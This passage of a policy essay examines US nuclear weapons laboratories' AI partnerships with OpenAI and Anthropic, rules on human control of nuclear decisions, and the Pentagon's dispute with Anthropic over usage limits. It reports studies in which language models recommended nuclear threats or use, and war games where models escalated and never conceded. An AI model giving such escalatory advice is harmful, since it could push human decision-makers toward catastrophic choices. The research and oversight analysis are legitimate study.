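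The laboratories also contribute data, supercomputers and physical experiments. Los Alamos National Laboratory stressed that its facilities generate data "unavailable anywhere else in the world". *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a loop in which AI helps design simulations, the laboratories' supercomputers run them, and the results can train better AI. The experiments matter as much as the data, because they let scientists check whether a model's answer is true.

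Finally, leaders say that the government needs to understand these models from the inside. Generous and colleagues want the laboratories to run large numbers of AI agents on weapons problems to learn, before powerful models spread, what adversaries could do with them. This is a good argument for giving experts access to the models, but less clearly one for using them in routine weapons work. OpenAI gave Los Alamos National Laboratory models and insights into how they function for a joint study of biology and safety.

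### Is "security" a euphemism?

Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group based near Livermore, criticises the Genesis Mission at Livermore in detail, though it doesn't discuss the OpenAI or Anthropic agreements. It points out that about 89% of Livermore's requested 2027 budget is for nuclear weapons activities, and concludes that the laboratory's AI work is mostly related to weapons too. That conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the budget alone. The group is more convincing when it says that projects described as basic science can strengthen the people, machines and models that weapons work relies on.

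The laboratories can reply that they aren't hiding much. They named plutonium ageing, and Bob Webster, Los Alamos's deputy director for weapons, talked to a reporter about weapons simulation. They also regard a reliable deterrent as a way to prevent war, so for them "nuclear security" includes the warheads.

OpenAI's wording is harder to defend. *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published almost a year after the move to classified work, says that Venado is being used to explore how AI reasoning can "support complex research", but doesn't mention warheads. The uses made public so far suggest that OpenAI's nuclear work mostly supports the upkeep of the arsenal, but someone who read only the company's announcements could reasonably think it was mostly about loose nuclear material and arms control.

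### Faster design and the arms race

Ziomek's *Letter to the Editor*, reposted by Tri-Valley CAREs, warns that AI could let Livermore design and modernise weapons faster just after the expiry of New START, the last major treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still commits the United States to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarmament. Faster weapons research doesn't breach that commitment by itself, but it makes it harder to persuade other countries that Washington takes the commitment seriously.

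There is a reasonable arms control argument for using AI at the weapons laboratories. Good simulation lets the United States do without nuclear tests. If AI makes scientists more confident in old warheads, it weakens the case for testing again, and if one power resumed testing, others would probably follow. The argument is strong for maintenance but weak for new designs, because a novel warhead could create the doubts that make people want a test.

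The laboratories could also point out that factories, plutonium pits and slow approvals hold up new weapons, rather than a lack of ideas. That argument is less reassuring now that DOE has set a challenge to speed up the handoff to production.

Another problem with Mason's argument about surprise is that Chinese and Russian laboratory directors can also say that the only way to learn what AI can do for weapons is to try it. Each side's research will then look to the other like preparation. Generous and colleagues admit that readying many new options "could invite a destabilizing arms race". They propose norms and confidence-building measures for military AI, but no limit on the search for weapons.

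At least one group that works to reduce nuclear dangers supports working with companies. NTI (2025), a study published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends that Congress create new ways to bring commercial innovators into nuclear security, and that modernisation emphasise innovation over replacing Cold War systems. These recommendations leave open what the companies should work on.

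### Errors in dangerous places

Language models make confident mistakes, which could be dangerous in laboratory buildings that contain plutonium and high explosives. Tri-Valley CAREs describes several risks, including faulty safety paperwork. If an AI tool summarises a safety requirement wrongly or relies on an old record, workers could get the wrong protective equipment, or a dangerous job could go ahead. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report on the weakening of nuclear regulation, raises a related concern about using generative AI to speed up licensing for civil and defence nuclear facilities.

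The standard reply is that people check the output, and the laboratories do have a strong tradition of checking. At the OpenAI event, one of the directors said that staff don't believe their own simulations until they have convinced themselves the results are real. The director added that AI makes such checks more valuable because its reasoning is so poorly understood.

The strength of this reply depends on the task. Scientists can check simulation code for errors against decades of test data, but they have nothing similar for a safety plan, where an omission may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. So the Genesis plan to speed up safety planning at hazardous sites is more worrying than chatbots that help physicists write code.

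Remarks by Kim Budil, Livermore's director, also weaken the reply that relies on human review. She said there were good reasons for the deliberate, conservative culture around high-consequence work, but that it was "not really fit for purpose in this environment". Human review consists largely of that caution. The laboratory used to let its weapons and other mission staff adopt new tools at their own pace, and she no longer thinks that works. Tri-Valley CAREs asks for firmer safeguards: written standards for when staff may use AI, independent verification, records of uncertainty, and someone accountable when a recommendation is wrong.

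Review could also get worse over time. Mason said that physicists learn only by doing problems, and wondered how the laboratories will find experts once AI can do them for students.

### What the companies gain

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who dismissed Anthropic's nuclear classifier as security theatre, also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to very sensitive government data. She was talking about safeguards testing, but her concern applies at least as much to supplying the laboratories with models.

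Venado's isolation from the internet offers some protection, since OpenAI doesn't automatically receive what scientists type. Using the model also leaves its weights unchanged, though further training would alter them. Keating writes that old test results now serve as training data for AI. If anyone trained OpenAI's model on those results, that copy could contain weapons secrets and would have to stay under guard. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has said whether this has happened.

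Data is harder to control outside the classified networks. CSIS notes that the government plans to share large scientific datasets among laboratories, universities and companies, and that thieves will target the partner with the weakest security. It also warns that a spy who breaks in to steal commercial AI secrets might appear to be probing nuclear systems, and that Washington could respond far more harshly than it would to ordinary theft.

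The companies don't seem to be making much money from this yet. In July 2026 OpenAI offered about 2,000 Genesis researchers $4 million of access to its coding tool, or roughly $2,000 each, and up to $10 million of usage for $2.5 million. These terms suggest that it wants to become part of how laboratories work. OpenAI also gets expert feedback. More than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tested its models at a single event, and selected laboratory leaders will get new models early.

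Conflict-of-interest rules are supposed to keep such relationships honest. Budil said that the laboratories spend too much time worrying about conflicts of interest and fairness, and called this "just dumb in this environment". She sees AI companies as peers, like academic partners, and wants staff to move back and forth between the companies and the laboratories. Outsiders can't examine the classified work, so these rules are among the few protections the public has. Her impatience with slow procurement is understandable, but she didn't propose anything to replace the rules.

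Tri-Valley CAREs asks DOE to disclose each project's scope, funding, location, participating companies and connections to weapons programmes. DOE could publish most of that without revealing any physics.

### Consent, and the next supplier

Many people who build or use ChatGPT never expected it to help maintain nuclear weapons. The closest precedent is Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that some Google employees refused to help build, as Keating recalls in his conversation with Anderson and colleagues. Employees have a fair claim to be told what their work is for, and can leave if they object. Users have a weaker claim, since people who buy software don't normally get a say in who else buys it. Both have more reason to complain if they joined the company or started using ChatGPT while OpenAI still banned military uses.

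A company can answer all of these objections by saying that the laboratories would use another supplier. Pruet made a similar point from the government's side when he told Dickman that partnering with industry was "the only possible path", because companies were so far ahead. Several firms now sell comparable models, and the laboratories could run one with downloadable weights without anyone's permission. One company's refusal would probably slow the work and lower its quality somewhat, but wouldn't end it.

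Companies also say that taking part gives them influence. OpenAI called the partnership a chance to "help guide" how AI reshapes geopolitics. The defence that the laboratories could easily replace a supplier weakens this one, because a replaceable supplier has little leverage when it threatens to leave and has to rely on persuasion.

AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon, a different customer, suggest that they have some influence, though it is limited. Anthropic insisted on limits to military uses of Claude, and the government ordered agencies to stop working with it, though DOE later listed it as a partner again. *Pentagon Demanded OpenAI Build AI That 'Rarely Says No' to Military Orders* (Puri, 2026) reports on a released Pentagon document that describes OpenAI models with minimal refusal rates. OpenAI and officials dispute whether that wording reached the final contract, but the document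 suggests what at least some officials wanted from a supplier.

Pruet's remark also implies that the leading companies have more bargaining power together than any has alone. If the government depends on a handful of firms, those firms could all insist on the same modest conditions, such as published criteria for reviewing uses or independent checks on safety-critical work. The laboratories would then find it much harder to get a comparable model without accepting those conditions.

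## Could these partnerships bring AI into decisions to use nuclear weapons?

The weapons laboratories have no say in whether the United States uses a nuclear weapon. Only the president can order its use, and the Defense Department runs the systems that warn of an attack and carry out an order. OpenAI's model at Los Alamos is therefore unlikely to influence a launch decision. But OpenAI and other AI companies also supply the Defense Department directly, and AI is more likely to reach nuclear decisions that way.

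### From warning to launch

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile fired from a nearby submarine takes less. In a surprise attack, nuclear command and control would have to go through five stages in that time.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missiles | Pick out real launches in noisy data |
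| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and where it is heading | Combine reports and estimate the chance of a false alarm |
| Advice | Commanders brief the president on possible responses | Summarise the situation, compare or draft options |
| Order | The president decides and confirms their identity with a code | Make the decision, which US policy rules out |
| Execution | Crews check that the order is authentic and launch | Relay the order or carry it out |

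A president might also consider using nuclear weapons weeks into a crisis. Staff would then have time to write intelligence summaries and compare plans, which is the kind of work people already use language models for.

The laboratories run none of these stages, though they make some of the equipment. Los Alamos and Sandia build satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and Sandia designs the locks that stop a warhead from working without the right code. Building this equipment gives laboratory staff no part in the decision, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described any work on such equipment.

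### What the rules on human control cover

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that neither defined control nor provided a way to verify it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now said something similar.

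American policy under Biden went further. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning, assessment and advice. In October 2024, guidance accompanying Biden's national security memorandum on AI prohibited agencies from using AI to remove that human. Congress added in that year's defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order.

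In June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds the earlier memorandum's "associated guidance" and does not mention nuclear weapons. The explicit prohibition therefore seems to have lapsed, unless officials restored it in the classified annex or in the new governance policy that Trump required within 90 days.

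The Pentagon says its position hasn't changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* quotes a senior defence official as saying that a human remains in the loop on all decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons, and that nobody was considering giving the decision to AI. This assurance doesn't cover the work that informs those decisions.

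A bill in Congress has the same limitation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The House bill gives the Pentagon more discretion over military AI. By mid-October the House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

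US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, wants AI in the earlier stages. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders by processing information faster, but that it must never make the decision for them. This limit is sensible, but it is hard to keep if the person deciding has only a few minutes and can't check the analysis. Paul Dean, who leads the global nuclear programme at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, told the Inquirer that the question is how far AI will affect the human's judgement.

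Conventional war gives some idea of how much control a human in the loop can have. In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, retired admiral Mark Montgomery said the US military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day in its war on Iran and striking most of them. He said a human was still in the loop, but AI was doing work that used to take days. Nuclear decisions would be far rarer and involve much more senior people, but they might allow less time.

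### How laboratory work could still matter

The laboratories could affect nuclear decisions indirectly if officials come to trust a model because weapons scientists use it. The head of computing at Los Alamos told Vox that staff there quickly became dependent on their model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the military can replace a model on a classified network in minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

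However, the Pentagon is developing the same habits without help from the laboratories. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who says staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. There is good evidence that people come to rely on these tools, but no evidence that reliance at Los Alamos has changed anything at Strategic Command.

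Shared infrastructure is the best documented connection. In his June memorandum, Trump told the energy and defence secretaries and the intelligence agencies to start joint exchanges of AI data and models for shared missions within 120 days. He also told the Energy Department to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, in which the AI companies are partners. The same month, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for secret nuclear weapons information, built with Amazon. A model adapted for weapons scientists could reach military analysts through such exchanges, but Trump did not specify the models or missions, and no public information connects the exchanges to nuclear command and control.

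Staff with security clearances are another possible connection. OpenAI has cleared researchers who advise on the laboratories' work, and it says cleared employees are also involved in its Pentagon deployment. It hasn't said whether these are the same people. If they are, they could carry useful knowledge of a model's failures from one customer to the other, as well as commercial relationships.

The laboratories may also have set a precedent, though Anthropic would probably have worked with the Pentagon without the NNSA. When Anthropic disclosed that the NNSA was testing Claude in a top secret environment, Axios described the test as paving the way for similar partnerships with other agencies. Anthropic agreed to work on classified military networks later in 2024. But the Inquirer attributes its head start to Amazon, an Anthropic investor that had spent years building classified clouds for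 the intelligence agencies, and to the defence contractor Palantir, which offered Claude to military users.

The Pentagon now has little need for a precedent from the laboratories. In May 2026, it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### How models behave in nuclear scenarios

If models inform these decisions, their recommendations matter. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, published the largest test so far. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate to nuclear war. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added sentences to raise the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, for about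 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of responses, and nearly all of these were threats. Claude never recommended using a nuclear weapon. Google's Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9% of responses, but also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

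The models' answers often changed when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation came from the test itself, because the researchers used a setting that makes models vary their answers and shuffled the order of the options each time. A military user could choose a more consistent setting, but that would only hide how close the model was to recommending something else.

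The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different doctrines and the models often referred to them. The added sentences raised the rate most for the Chinese model DeepSeek, by 8 percentage points.

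Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, a war-game study from February 2026, sounds much more alarming. Frontier models led opposing states through simulated nuclear crises lasting many turns. According to press reports, nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Jensen and colleagues' summary of the study says the norm against nuclear use did not restrain the models. Threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure, models sometimes reduced their violence but never made concessions.

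The 2% and 95% figures differ partly because the first is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games, each with many chances to use a weapon. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because a model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time would need about 150 independent decisions to have a 95% chance of choosing it at least once (1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95). The games also let each model react to an opponent's threats, which a single question doesn't allow, and the two studies used different scenarios and models.

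Neither study shows how likely AI advice is to cause a nuclear war. Payne's models played leaders, whereas a real adviser's recommendation goes to a person who can reject it. The benchmark left out options that a careful adviser might want, such as asking for more information. When the researchers offered "None of the above" on a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time. Without a human comparison, we don't know whether experts would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the models did. Companies have also since released newer models, which may behave differently.

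The benchmark shows that a president's staff could get quite different advice by choosing another model or by asking the same one twice. A single confident recommendation would therefore be misleading, so anyone using a model for this work should at least run each question many times and look at the spread of answers.

### The Pentagon contracts and Anthropic's two refusals

The companies' influence over such uses depends on whether they can limit what a customer does after the sale. Anthropic tested this with the Pentagon in 2026.

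In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Documents that Biddle obtained show that the companies agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage" or "military decision making", and that information would flow in both directions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models.

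Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but wouldn't let a supplier restrict lawful uses. According to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

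The two sides also disagreed about how Amodei had answered a question on missile defence. A defence official said that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had in effect told the Pentagon to call and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called that account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to allow Claude in missile defence.

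Shooting down a missile is not a decision to use a nuclear weapon, so we can learn little from the story about launch authority. It does show why supplier limits alarm the Pentagon. If the official is right, the military would have needed permission with only minutes to act. But the contract could have settled the matter in advance if Anthropic is right, in which case this argument for unrestricted use fails.

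### The government's response and OpenAI's deal

On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given to an American company.

Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just taken Anthropic's side in a television interview, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes a statement by Altman that the agreement included two principles: a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons.

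These principles sound like Anthropic's two limits, but the second may be weaker because a commander can be responsible for what a weapon does without approving each strike. Altman also said that the Pentagon already reflected the principles in law and policy, so it is unclear whether the contract would still bind the Pentagon if the policy changed.

OpenAI's stated safeguards were partly technical. mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them use* quotes the company as saying it keeps full control of its safety systems, supplies the model through the cloud and has security-cleared staff "in the loop". OpenAI probably has less control at Los Alamos, where the model runs on an isolated machine.

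The Pentagon memo that CBS News obtained, dated 6 March, doesn't support accounts that nuclear command was exempt from the ban. It allowed exemptions for any mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", and only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant them. Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that officials were to prioritise removing Claude from systems supporting missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. This instruction may mean that Claude was in some of those systems, but it could equally have been a precaution.

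Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that a second memo, in April, dropped the phrase about supply chain risk and moved the deadline to 29 September. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by mid-September. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake and some users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic had kept its limits but lost the customer, and the work continued with other suppliers.

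### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

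On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented; she thought the law was aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Unless the full court reverses the decision, the government can treat a supplier's insistence on limits as a security risk under at least one law, which gives other companies a strong reason not to insist on them.

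### What happened to the NNSA's work with Anthropic

Trump's order also covered the Energy Department, although the department's work with Anthropic wasn't part of the dispute. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. The review left it uncertain whether Claude would still be tested for dangerous nuclear knowledge and supplied to Livermore.

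The department has not published the result. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has said publicly whether the testing stopped, continued or resumed. There are signs that the ban was never complete. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reported in September that many federal agencies still used Claude in some capacity. The Energy Department again listed Anthropic as a Genesis partner in October, but neither source shows whether the testing continued.

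Trump's June memorandum may have made the testing easier to continue. Under it, national security agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements" and sharing intelligence about threats. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos and that the memorandum allowed a waiver for it. Testing Claude for nuclear dangers would fit the same exception well.

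The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a model they depend on, or materially change it without approval. OpenAI probably couldn't do any of this to its model on Venado anyway. But The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) points out that the memorandum doesn't make other agencies adopt the Pentagon's standard of allowing all lawful uses. The Energy Department therefore seems free to accept written limits on what its laboratories do with a model, including a ban on passing it to anyone who works on nuclear command and control, though no company has announced such a limit.
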